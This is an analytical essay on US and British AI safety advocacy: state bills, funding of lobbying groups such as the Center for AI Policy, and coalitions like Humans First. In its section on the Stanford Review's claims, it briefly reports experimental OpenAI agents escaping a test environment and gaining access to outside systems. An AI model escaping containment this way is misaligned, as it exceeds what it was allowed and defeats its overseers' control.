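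Legislators introduced the first bills on 7 December. They included AB 1 by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had chaired the Assembly committee that examined both of Wiener's bills. AB 1 would put independent evaluators inside AI companies and create an emergency shutdown power. It would also lower the computing threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, which is low enough to cover a model the size of GPT-4.

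SB 27, by Senator Josh Becker, goes further. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that could go to AI research and make companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. The state could also limit how quickly models improve. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, writes in *RTFB* that SB 27 would have been politically unthinkable a year earlier. SB 27 is closer to the pause that advocates asked for in 2023 than anything in SB 1047.

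Encode, which sponsored both of Wiener's bills, also sponsors these two. Its co-sponsor is now the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose department sponsors only a handful of bills a year. Encode was on the losing side of the SB 1047 fight, during which its EA allies were publicly attacked, but two years later it had gained a much more powerful partner.

According to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, neither bill has yet faced a vote, and the new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. SB 27 in particular would cost the leading companies far more than SB 53 does. If cost decides how hard companies fight a bill, they should oppose SB 27 at least as strongly as they opposed SB 1047, even though some of their employees have already welcomed it.

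## Did fear of bad publicity make funders hold back?

Funders held back a little, and FTX was one of the reasons. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, narrowed his giving in 2024 partly because he felt answerable for everything he funded. But the causes he dropped had little to do with lobbying for AI laws, and donors had been wary of lobbying well before FTX failed. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), the group that looks most as if it lost funding because donors were nervous, raised money easily in 2024, after both scandals, and didn't run out until 2025.

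Donors' caution matters because a senator can't take advice from a lobbyist whom nobody has hired.

### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP began in June 2023 with four volunteers, none of whom had worked in politics. It openly called for Congress to pass laws against catastrophic AI risk. According to its executive director, Jason Green-Lowe, it had ten staff by January 2025 and held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years.

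CAIP's main product was a model bill, the Responsible AI Act, published in April 2024. The bill required outside audits of the most advanced models and let a small government office block a model if the audit was inadequate. It also covered legal liability, sales of AI chips and emergency powers. CAIP wanted the government to be able to impose a pause in AI development, though it was not asking for one. In April 2025 it rewrote the bill to appeal to Republicans, and the new version relied more on private auditors and less on regulators.

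Congress did not adopt the bill, but CAIP had smaller successes. Three offices accepted its changes to their draft AI bills, though none of those bills passed. CAIP was also the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have provided $5 million to develop ways for sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers.

So CAIP had good access but very little effect on legislation. Green-Lowe expected this. He planned to have a detailed proposal and trusted contacts ready for when a disaster made Congress want to act. He thought advocates had wasted one such chance in spring 2023, when politicians were alarmed about AI but nobody had a bill to give them. If he was right, the harm from losing CAIP might not be visible until the next crisis.

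### Why CAIP lost its donors

CAIP needed about $1.6 million a year. Green-Lowe recalls that in 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected CAIP in March 2024 with a form letter that gave no reasons. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several other funders also turned it down, and its funding fell by more than half. By May it had $150,000 left, enough for about five weeks, and it closed soon afterwards.

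Funders' reluctance doesn't fit the timing of the scandals well. If FTX, the OpenAI crisis or Politico's investigation of October 2023 had frightened donors, they should have been most reluctant in 2024, but CAIP raised money so easily that year that its main difficulty was hiring. Reputation did matter, as Green-Lowe writes that CAIP's standing among funders had "quietly plummeted", but this was one small organisation's reputation among people who mostly sympathised with its aims.

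The best evidence that funders feared bad publicity is a phrase in Open Philanthropy's email rejecting CAIP. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had an "especially high bar" for groups that lobby, because "heightened sensitivities and less favorable tax treatment make donor dollars scarce". It didn't explain the sensitivities, which could have been about newspapers, party politics or something else. Its other reasons were that it doubted CAIP's "political aptitudes" and thought several other advocacy groups were now doing great work.

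In a comment on Green-Lowe's appeal for donations, someone who worked in government relations said there had been an effective effort, including by Politico, to tie AI safety groups to their funders, which made it riskier for prominent donors to support federal policy work. The commenter was familiar with Washington politics and had met Green-Lowe, but admitted to not knowing whether the coverage had affected any funder's decision. Another commenter accused the funders of buckling under "one or two hit pieces" but offered no more evidence.

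A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund feared that CAIP was blurring the difference between unreliable AI and AI that kills everyone, and that it would give up honest talk about extinction to gain influence. A donor trying to avoid ridicule would have had the opposite worry, that CAIP talked about extinction too much.

CAIP also had internal problems. A former employee who wrote about the closure said it had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise. Staff disagreed about what CAIP should do, and two of the founding team left early. One was Thomas Larsen, a co-founder whom many AI safety funders knew and trusted. He left in spring 2024 after finding political change harder than he expected. When readers suggested his departure explained the refusals, Green-Lowe agreed it was among the most important parts of the story, though he thought funders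 had given it far too much weight.

Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work, and that together they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A bad opinion can spread quickly among so few people. One adviser to another fund told CAIP that he or she was "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". This could explain why so many funders said no within a few months, even if none of them was thinking about the press.

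Green-Lowe's own explanation was that funders had no written standards and preferred research because most of them had been researchers. He counted about four people with academic backgrounds for every political expert on the major funders' AI teams. None of his rejections included a score or named a target that CAIP had missed. His complaint about vagueness seems fair, but without stated reasons it is also hard to tell whether funders were embarrassed about EA or had a low opinion of CAIP. A preference for research also can't explain why donors were so generous in 2024.

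### How much money went to advocacy

No major funder seems to publish yearly totals that separate AI research from political advocacy. The former CAIP employee looked through public grant lists and found that less than 2% of AI safety money went to direct advocacy, meaning lobbying and similar contact with policymakers. Allowing for unreported grants, he was 90% confident that the true share was between 1% and 15%. Someone familiar with the field guessed 2.5%. Applied to total spending of about $800 million a year, that gives:

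0.025 × $800 million = $20 million a year

The total is also a guess, ranging from $400 million to $2 billion, so advocacy could have received anywhere from $4 million to $300 million. CAIP's former staff also had a reason to think the share was too small.

Individual grants are more reliable evidence. The examples below come from Open Philanthropy's list of grants, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, and its notes on grants to the Center for Responsible Innovation and the Center for AI Safety.

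| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| University of Oxford | AI Governance Initiative | $5.4 million |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | General support, February 2025 | $3.0 million |
| Center for Responsible Innovation | Promoting AI issues, policy research, education | $3.0 million over two years |
| Global Shield | Advocacy on global catastrophic risks | $2.3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | Research, building the field, advocacy | $1.9 million |

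The Center for Responsible Innovation is the sister charity of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigned against the moratorium on state AI laws. Its grant from Open Philanthropy was nearly as large per year as CAIP's whole budget. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to fund public advocacy on AI when it trusted the group doing it.

Fear of bad publicity is a more plausible explanation for the Center for AI Safety's grant, which Open Philanthropy called an "exit grant", meant to cover about a year while the Center found other donors. The Center had taken money from FTX, and its lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047. A funder worried about appearances might well have stopped funding it. But Open Philanthropy gave no reason, and it also made an exit grant to FABRIC, which it supported under a different programme that brought people into work on catastrophic risks.

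These figures can't show whether advocacy's share fell after November 2022. The number of advocacy groups clearly grew, since CAIP was founded in 2023 and Open Philanthropy cited the improved state of the field when it turned CAIP down. That growth makes a general retreat by donors unlikely. But ChatGPT probably caused much of it, so FTX may still have made funders somewhat more cautious.

### Older reasons for caution

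Open Philanthropy already preferred experts before either scandal. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, written before FTX collapsed, opens with the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. Two American foundations paid for a task force on the danger that nuclear weapons and materials would reach terrorists or hostile states, and the task force's report became influential. A funder that follows this model will look for respected specialists who can write such reports, and will be less interested in organising voters.

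Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, still held a version of this view in 2025. He said that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks had come from dozens of people working mostly behind the scenes for years. But he also thought that the greatest obstacle was a lack of political will, and that people who expected superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly and repeatedly. Someone worried about bad publicity for AI safety would be very unlikely to encourage that.

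American tax law also favours research over lobbying. Donors can deduct gifts to an ordinary charity, or 501(c)(3), but the charity may spend only a limited part of its budget on lobbying. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), which may lobby freely but can't offer donors the deduction. Many foundations and company matching schemes find it difficult or impossible to give to such groups. These rules would have made it harder for CAIP to raise money, whatever people thought of EA.

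Funders also feared making AI safety a partisan issue, as climate change had become in the United States. A clumsy lobbyist can turn a congressional office against a cause for years, whereas a bad research paper usually just wastes money. CAIP tried to reduce the partisan risk by courting both parties, and one of its lobbyists had been legislative director for a Republican congressman. The danger was real and might even have justified the high standard that CAIP failed to meet.

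Open Philanthropy did pay for political campaigns on other subjects. Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* describes support for groups in Japan and Korea that advocate for foreign aid. When it announced its new name, Coefficient Giving (2025) also took some credit for SB 79, a California housing law written by Scott Wiener. In the same announcement, it described its AI work as supporting researchers and organisations and named no AI law, although Newsom had signed one, SB 53, seven weeks earlier. This suggests that it was more guarded about AI than about housing, but it may also have done less to help pass SB 53.

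### What Moskovitz was worried about

In mid-2024 Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, announced that it would stop funding several small causes, which made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Open Philanthropy, which advised the foundation on grants, would also have to meet a higher standard when recommending unusual projects.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that lost Open Philanthropy funding, blames concern about reputation. In the podcast *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he claims that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation in mid-2023 or early 2024. He says a project then had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because staff had too little contact with him to argue for exceptions. These dates fit the scandals better than anything in CAIP's story does. But Habryka was an aggrieved former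 grantee, and Open Philanthropy sent only a written response.

Moskovitz thought "reputation risk" was too narrow a description. He cared about what he was responsible for, and wrote that he was tired of seeing someone he loathed on a public platform "only to discover I paid for the platform". He also said that defending controversial grants took time and energy, which he had less of than money. Some of the attacks he wanted to avoid came from effective altruists who argued with him about what he should fund. He had deferred to others for a long time as the movement grew, and had come to regret it.

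In the same discussion, Moskovitz said he had hoped that Bankman-Fried's FTX foundation would make him one large donor among several. When it disappeared, he became "quite fixated" on the lack of other donors. Having a second foundation had not protected him either, because outsiders now saw him as "just another 'adherent of SBF's worldview'". This is the clearest statement by a major funder that FTX affected how he thought about his giving. It also shows that, apart from the lost grants, FTX's collapse made people more likely to hold Moskovitz responsible for whatever EA did.

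Moskovitz could have become more cautious even without FTX. He mentioned "anxiety about potential retribution from our national political work", which he described as arguably not part of EA. He was also unpopular in San Francisco because of a 2019 grant to a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though the grant was for unrelated work.

The cuts also don't look like a retreat from AI safety. They affected work on insect and wild animal welfare and on whether AI systems could have moral status, and Moskovitz said that AI safety deserved more of his attention. He did worry that research on digital minds would make people think of the *Terminator* films when they heard about AI risk, so he dropped that subject to protect AI safety.

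### Conservative groups

Good Ventures' limits did affect AI policy in one area. After Republicans won control of the White House and Congress in November 2024, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", though he said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change. He denied that Good Ventures avoided everything even slightly conservative, since it funded groups that regularly worked with Republicans, including the Horizon fellowship.

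Muehlhauser also said that Open Philanthropy regularly sent conservative proposals to other donors, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for them. His team had looked for years and found few it thought were good enough. Habryka replied that the limit itself discouraged people from starting such groups. They could both be right, because a conservative who hears that the largest donor isn't interested may never apply, and Muehlhauser would then see few good applications.

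It is hard to name a Republican meeting or vote that AI safety lost because funders held back. Horizon placed fellows in more Republican than Democratic congressional offices, and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium on state AI laws for their own reasons. The more likely harm is that some conservative organisations were never founded. They could have argued for testing or reporting rules in terms familiar to Trump's officials, and would have been most useful in early 2025, when the new administration was deciding which parts of Biden's policy to keep. Good Ventures began considering a wider range of conservative AI work in October 2025, after most of that year's losses.

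Nobody involved attributed the limit to FTX or the OpenAI board. Moskovitz was a major donor to Democrats, and such a donor might not want to fund conservative advocacy however good EA's reputation was. So even if AI safety lost some Republican allies because of the limit, the scandals were probably not the main reason.

### A new name and new donors

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that outsiders treated the old name as a synonym for Good Ventures, even though the organisation now worked with many donors, and that people confused it with better-known organisations. It doesn't mention effective altruism or the scandals. An organisation trying to escape a bad reputation would probably not admit it, but the stated reason is believable. Coefficient Giving reports that donors other than Good Ventures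 gave more than $100 million through it in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. Those sums cover all its causes, including large funds for lead poisoning and economic growth, so they don't show how much more went to AI.

The bigger change came from people who worked in AI. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, a guide updated just after the midterm elections, reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports binding rules for the leading AI companies. That would have paid for CAIP for 25 years, and is twice the best guess for what all AI safety donors had been spending on direct advocacy in a year. Gage also identifies the donors behind several super PACs on the same side:

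| Group | Main donors named |
|---|---|
| Public First's super PACs | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic researchers |
| You Can Push Back | Chris Larsen, co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple |
| Dream NYC | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and two unions of teachers and academics |

Super PACs that wanted more AI regulation spent $44.4 million on the elections, while those on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Some of the $44.4 million came from groups more worried about who controls AI than about extinction. Even so, donors were no longer too wary to fund visible politics, and they spent much of this money while Trump's officials were attacking EA by name.

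Election spending does not replace everything CAIP did. After CAIP closed, the former employee knew of no other advocacy group still developing a comprehensive federal bill on catastrophic risk. More money for that kind of work may be coming, since Hazell expects AI safety grants to soon pass $1 billion a year.

The new donors create new reputational problems. FTX once owned a large stake in Anthropic, and Bankman-Fried worked at Jane Street before he founded FTX. Opponents can still call AI safety an EA project, and they can now add that an AI company is paying for rules that might hurt its competitors.

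Dependence on AI money could also limit what advocates ask for. One commenter on CAIP's appeal suspected that funders with investments in AI companies avoided groups that might slow AI down, though he wasn't sure this had hurt CAIP. Jaan Tallinn is a counterexample, because he invested early in Anthropic and still helped fund CAIP. But a group funded by Anthropic could lose its next grant if it campaigns for a law that Anthropic opposes.

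Guardrails Alliance told reporters after the election that its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic", according to Gage. Its own donors include AI industry employees, so it presumably meant money from the companies and their billionaire investors. If it succeeds, voters may not distinguish Anthropic's $40 million from the money that Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz's founders gave to the other side.

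## Did new messengers free AI safety from its link to effective altruism?

New messengers only partly freed AI safety from its link to effective altruism (EA). By late 2026, union leaders, clergy, bereaved parents and some of President Trump's best-known supporters were calling for limits on advanced AI, and few of them had any connection to EA. But established AI safety groups had brought many of them together, so opponents could still trace the campaign back to EA's people and money. The newcomers also tended to care more about jobs, children or data centres than about losing control of AI.

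### The superintelligence statement

O'Brien's *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* (2025) reports that on 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task. The ban would end only when there was "broad scientific consensus" that companies could build such AI safely, and "strong public buy-in".

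Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, names signatories from an unusual range of backgrounds:

| Background | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI research | Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell |
| Other Nobel laureates | Daron Acemoğlu, Beatrice Fihn, John Mather, Frank Wilczek |
| Government and national security | Mike Mullen, Susan Rice, Jon Wolfsthal, Mary Robinson |
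| Religion | Paolo Benanti (the Pope's AI adviser), Walter Kim, Johnnie Moore |
| Conservative media | Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck |
| Business | Richard Branson, Steve Wozniak |
| Entertainment and royalty | Stephen Fry, Joseph Gordon-Levitt, will.i.am, Prince Harry, Meghan |

Gordon-Levitt had well-known EA ties, but most of the others did not. Bengio, Russell and Wozniak had already signed the pause letter, so the clergy, security officials and conservative broadcasters were the more important additions. Bannon had worked in Trump's first White House. Moore, an evangelical leader, was one of Trump's earliest supporters, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. If working with an EA-linked group had damaged people's standing on the right in 2025, these men would have had good reason to refuse, though they may not have known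 that Jaan Tallinn helped found the institute.

More than 71,000 people signed, over twice as many as signed the pause letter. The new statement asked for more in that its ban had no end date. But the ban applied only to systems that nobody had built yet, so a business owner could sign the statement and keep using every existing model.

The call for a ban had no obvious effect on the White House. Transformer notes that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had recently dismissed existential risk, and that David Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" a week earlier. No government has adopted the ban.

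### Unions, parents and former lab staff

The institute next recruited organisations. In January 2026 about 90 political and civic leaders met privately in New Orleans. Those who spoke to The Verge said Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had invited them. The meeting led to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (America's main union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the parents' group Parents RISE! and the youth group Design It For Us, alongside AI safety groups such as PauseAI.

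Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft the declaration. She told The Verge that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". The union evidently had its own concerns about AI before Tegmark called, so it is hard to dismiss as a front for EA.

By September the institute had Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders on the programme of the same event. *Coxon, Bernie and Bannon unite for "pro-human" AI* (Curi, 2026) lists other speakers, including Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco and Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot.

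Jacob Coxon, another speaker, had just resigned from Anthropic over safety fears, reportedly two months before his shares vested. Former lab staff are persuasive partly because they know the companies from the inside and often give up money to speak. But the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, doubts that Coxon was much of an outsider. He argues that Coxon belonged to an EA-linked network before he joined any lab, and that the network helped to publicise his resignation. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt. If his other claims are right, Coxon was already familiar to people in AI safety when the public first heard of him.

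### What the new allies wanted

Gage distinguishes two groups that campaign finance trackers often count together as "pro-safety" because both want stricter AI rules. The AI safety groups think that advanced AI itself could be catastrophic and want binding rules for the leading companies. The "AI populists", who include unions and Democratic organisers, think the problem is who controls AI. If one company built a perfectly controllable superintelligence and kept all the profits, it would realise the populists' worst fear but not the safety groups'. Gage also identifies "MAGA populists", Trump supporters who distrust big technology companies and have turned against data centres.

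Most of the allies' demands concerned harms that people could already see. Garcia wanted Congress to protect children from chatbots and social media. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*. On the right, The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names Senator Josh Hawley and the governors of Florida and Utah among the sceptics. Conservative critics mostly proposed limits on data centres and on minors' use of chatbots, and were vaguer about jobs, an awkward subject for Republicans.

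| Demand | Supporters | Likely effect on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on children's use of chatbots | Parents' groups, some Republicans | Very small |
| Limits on data centres | Sanders, local campaigners, MAGA populists | Could slow the training of larger models |
| Protection from job losses | Unions | Small, unless it slows the industry |
| Government vetting of frontier models | AI safety groups, some Trump supporters | Direct |

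Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* explains that AI safety advocates had long worried that any eventual law would cover these subjects and leave out extinction. The risk is real, since the Seismic Foundation, an AI safety marketing group cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. But advocates who talked only about extinction would have had far fewer allies. *Announcing Humans in Control*, the launch post of a new cross-party group, describes a compromise in which volunteers raise jobs, scams and child safety alongside catastrophic risk.

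### Humans First

Humans First set out to bring AI safety to people who would never listen to an effective altruist, but opponents exposed its origins within weeks of its launch.

Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* podcast, met Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety in 2025. Allen thought their predictions of ruin were exaggerated but compelling enough to start a popular movement. He said in Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* that they began discussing such a movement that summer. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague from the Center incorporated what became Humans First.

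The group went public in March as a nonpartisan movement with two wings. Alexander McCoy, a former marine who had organised events for Kamala Harris's presidential campaign, led the left wing. The right wing was led by Amy Kremer, a founder of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She had also helped to organise the Trump rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. The group's first big campaign urged politicians to refuse money from the largest AI companies and their investors.

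That month about 75 people attended a Humans First meeting in a Manhattan church. Half an hour after it began, Sacks shared an article about the group by the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel and called it "a censorship power play". According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, more than 21 million people viewed the post. Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, called the article "troubling".

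In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Schachtel points out that the founders of Humans First worked at the Center for AI Safety, that EA's largest funder had given the Center more than $12 million, and that the group's website mentioned none of this. He was largely right about the group's origins. Jeremy Ornstein, one of the organisers, confirmed to NBC News that the Center had incubated Humans First and lent it money. Schachtel's other main claim, that the group existed to censor conservatives, is based on his view of what EA groups mean by "safety", not on anything its founders had proposed.

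The Center, which had once depended heavily on EA money, replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better". The reply shows how strongly even EA's former grantees wanted to avoid the label.

In April Humans First became an openly conservative organisation under Kremer. She said the left and right spoke to their supporters too differently to share a group. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, argues that the EA accusations also played a significant part, because several of the accusers had influence with Trump. Allen left because he wanted the movement to stay out of party politics. McCoy also left, after helping to plan a separate left-wing group.

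The change didn't satisfy the critics. On 18 May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. The same day, the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) asked whether Kremer was the "witting or unwitting conservative face" of an EA campaign. Kremer said she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz and didn't know who he was. She later acknowledged that the group had not repaid the Center's loan, but wouldn't say how large it was.

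*There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (Curtis, 2026) repeated the charge on the conservative site Townhall in July. A source told Axios that nobody in Humans First had "any access, visibility, or influence" in the White House (*AI scrambles the political map*, 2026). By October the group was promoting an "America First AI Policy" that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*), although visa restrictions are far removed from the Center's original concerns.

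### Did concealment make the damage worse?

It probably did among Trump's allies. Schachtel could tell conservatives that someone had tried to trick them, so he didn't have to persuade them that vetting AI models was a bad idea. The discovery also made it easier to dismiss people whose views were their own. The Bull Moose Project, an America First group quoted in the Washington Examiner, claimed that the EA movement hired Republican lobbyists "to provide them cover". Anyone who believes this claim can treat each new conservative ally as further evidence for it.

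But Sacks and Musk would both have had reasons to attack Humans First even if it had been open about its link to the Center. The White House also had reasons unrelated to EA to keep its distance. Humans First had begun organising protests against data centres, which the administration wanted built, and people had brought anti-Trump signs to some of the protests.

Outside Washington, the EA link seems to have mattered very little. Transformer's reporter attended a July protest of more than 30 people in New Jersey, few of whom knew anything about Humans First beyond its name. Some progressives had emailed the local organiser beforehand because they feared the group was too conservative. The accusations about EA circulated mostly on X and in private conversations in Washington, among a small audience that includes the people who decide federal policy.

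Groups can sponsor AI safety campaigns openly. The Center for AI Safety's name appears on the sign-up form for Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a campaign for an international slowdown led by online video creators. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Public First Action, the nonprofit that Anthropic funds, announced under its own name its attempt to win over Republicans. Opponents can still criticise the funding of such campaigns, but they can't present its discovery as a scandal.

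### The Stanford Review's claims

In October 2026 the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, published the much larger accusation that effective altruists made a "premeditated effort" to build support for a government-ordered slowdown (Wang, 2026, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*).

On 21 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and gained access to outside systems. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte introduced an amended bill on frontier AI. On 28 July, about 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to help slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, helped organise the letter.

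Wang's evidence about these events is mostly people's jobs, donations, funders and accounts on EA's online forum. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was later a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Hedley therefore does have an EA background, but the grant is very weak evidence about the letter because Hedley became a director in 2024, more than a year after FTX collapsed.

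The case against Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, is weaker. It relies on a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress, and a donation to a super PAC that Anthropic indirectly funds. Wang also notes that Anthropic is among the largest sources of donations to Lieu and Obernolte. Those donations are a fair reason to ask about the company's influence, but they don't show that effective altruists planned the two bills.

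A bill that appears within two days suggests that someone had prepared. Jason Green-Lowe had urged advocates to do so. Lobbyists for many causes do the same, and preparing for an incident is different from manufacturing public alarm about it. Lieu had also said years earlier that he needed to know what harm he was supposed to prevent. In July 2026 he said the danger was "no longer theoretical", which is enough to explain his change of mind.

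The organisers clearly coordinated the letter, which is normal for open letters. Showing that there was a premeditated campaign, as Wang describes, would require further evidence, such as messages from before 21 July that set out how to use an incident of this kind.

### Criticism from within

Some people who want to stop superintelligence also want EA to step aside. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that humanists should lead the fight, because EA has too many ties to AI companies and is too willing to let AI inherit the future. The second charge concerns the idea that AI systems could be worthy successors to humanity. In a related argument on the same website, Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety warned that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs.

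The charge of closeness has some basis, given Anthropic's donations and Moskovitz's investment in the company. But financial ties don't always determine what people support, as Tallinn's funding of the Center for AI Policy showed. California's SB 27 could be a better test in 2027. If Anthropic opposes the bill and EA-linked groups campaign for it, Williams's argument will look weaker. No prominent effective altruist seems to have published a reply yet.

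Critics on the left also focus on wealth and corporate power. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, mentions FTX's fraud but mainly accuses Silicon Valley's elite of using EA to justify an oligarchy. A union could distrust EA for this reason even without the fraud.

Meanwhile, many effective altruists were dropping the label. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who now identify only as working on AI safety. For many this may be a sincere change of priorities, but someone like Schachtel would see it as another attempt to hide their ties to effective altruism.

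### Did groups without EA ties get further?

The new messengers won some things that EA-linked groups had not, but usually because they asked for something different. New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on data centres after a progressive state senator, Kristen Gonzalez, and Governor Kathy Hochul both took up the issue. AI safety groups had concentrated on other laws, including the RAISE Act, which Hochul had already signed. According to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, the Texas Republican state senator Angela Paxton objected to the proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws because it would have undone protections for children. Legislators like Paxton helped the campaign against that moratorium reach Republicans whom AI safety groups would have struggled to reach alone.

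EA-linked groups could also get access when they worked on the same subjects. In March 2026 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on training crisis counsellors and collecting reports of harm from AI companions. Despite its history with FTX, the Center for AI Safety recruited Jeremy Pelter, a former acting US commerce secretary, to help run a new security institute, according to its announcement *CAIS names former xAI leader Devin Kim president*.

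Having no EA ties was not enough to influence Trump's White House either. In 2025 the AI Now Institute joined unions and civil rights groups in opposing an AI action plan "written by and for tech billionaires". Few people would have linked this coalition to effective altruism, but it had little success with the administration.

The fairest test would compare EA-linked and unconnected groups making the same request. The May letter comes closest, because Trump loyalists were asking for something AI safety groups had wanted for years. Two weeks later Trump ordered classified tests of models' hacking abilities, but he did not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the White House was already considering stronger regulation when the letter arrived, so the signatories may deserve little credit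 even for the tests. Their failure to get more suggests that how much they asked for mattered more than who was asking. But the letter came from Humans First, whose EA origins Sacks had publicised two months earlier, so we can't tell from it how an unconnected group would have fared.

The new allies could still accept a deal that AI safety groups would strongly oppose. Congress might, for example, offer parents a child-safety law in return for accepting a law that overrides state rules on frontier models. Garcia has already rejected that kind of bargain, telling Axios that parents would not accept a good version of the Kids Online Safety Act in exchange for "a bad AI law".

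## Did AI safety do better where fewer people had heard of effective altruism?

AI safety did not consistently do better where fewer people had heard of effective altruism (EA). The European Union adopted binding rules for frontier AI models, but people from EA-funded organisations helped write the guidance on those rules. Britain, where EA began, expanded its testing institute but passed no law. Japan, where few people have heard of EA, passed a law intended mainly to promote AI.

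### Who had heard of EA?

Nobody seems to have asked British, European or Chinese politicians what they knew about EA or the two scandals, so this section uses press coverage and staffing as rough substitutes.

Britain is a weak comparison with the United States because EA was well known in both countries. The movement started in Oxford, and newspapers including Byline Times (2023) covered its ties to Rishi Sunak's advisers before the Bletchley Park summit.

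In Brussels, at least specialists were familiar with EA. A Politico article summarised by NEWS.am linked the Future of Life Institute, which was lobbying on the EU's AI Act, to a controversial ideology popular with technology billionaires. AlgorithmWatch, a European campaign group, criticises EA by name in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It thinks that EA has gaps when applied to AI's social and political effects, and that it gets too much money because it suits Silicon Valley.

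EA has hardly any public presence in China, where independent groups also have little freedom to lobby. Public awareness of EA is probably highest in the United States and Britain, lower in the EU and far lower in China, but this ranking is a judgement rather than a measurement.

### Britain tested models but did not legislate

Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful AI models. It made the promise 19 months after FTX collapsed and seven months after the OpenAI crisis, so neither scandal had made the idea too embarrassing for the party to endorse.

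*King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (Jones, 2026) shows that the promise then shrank. In the first King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, ministers said only that they would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation". The May 2026 speech contained no AI bill.

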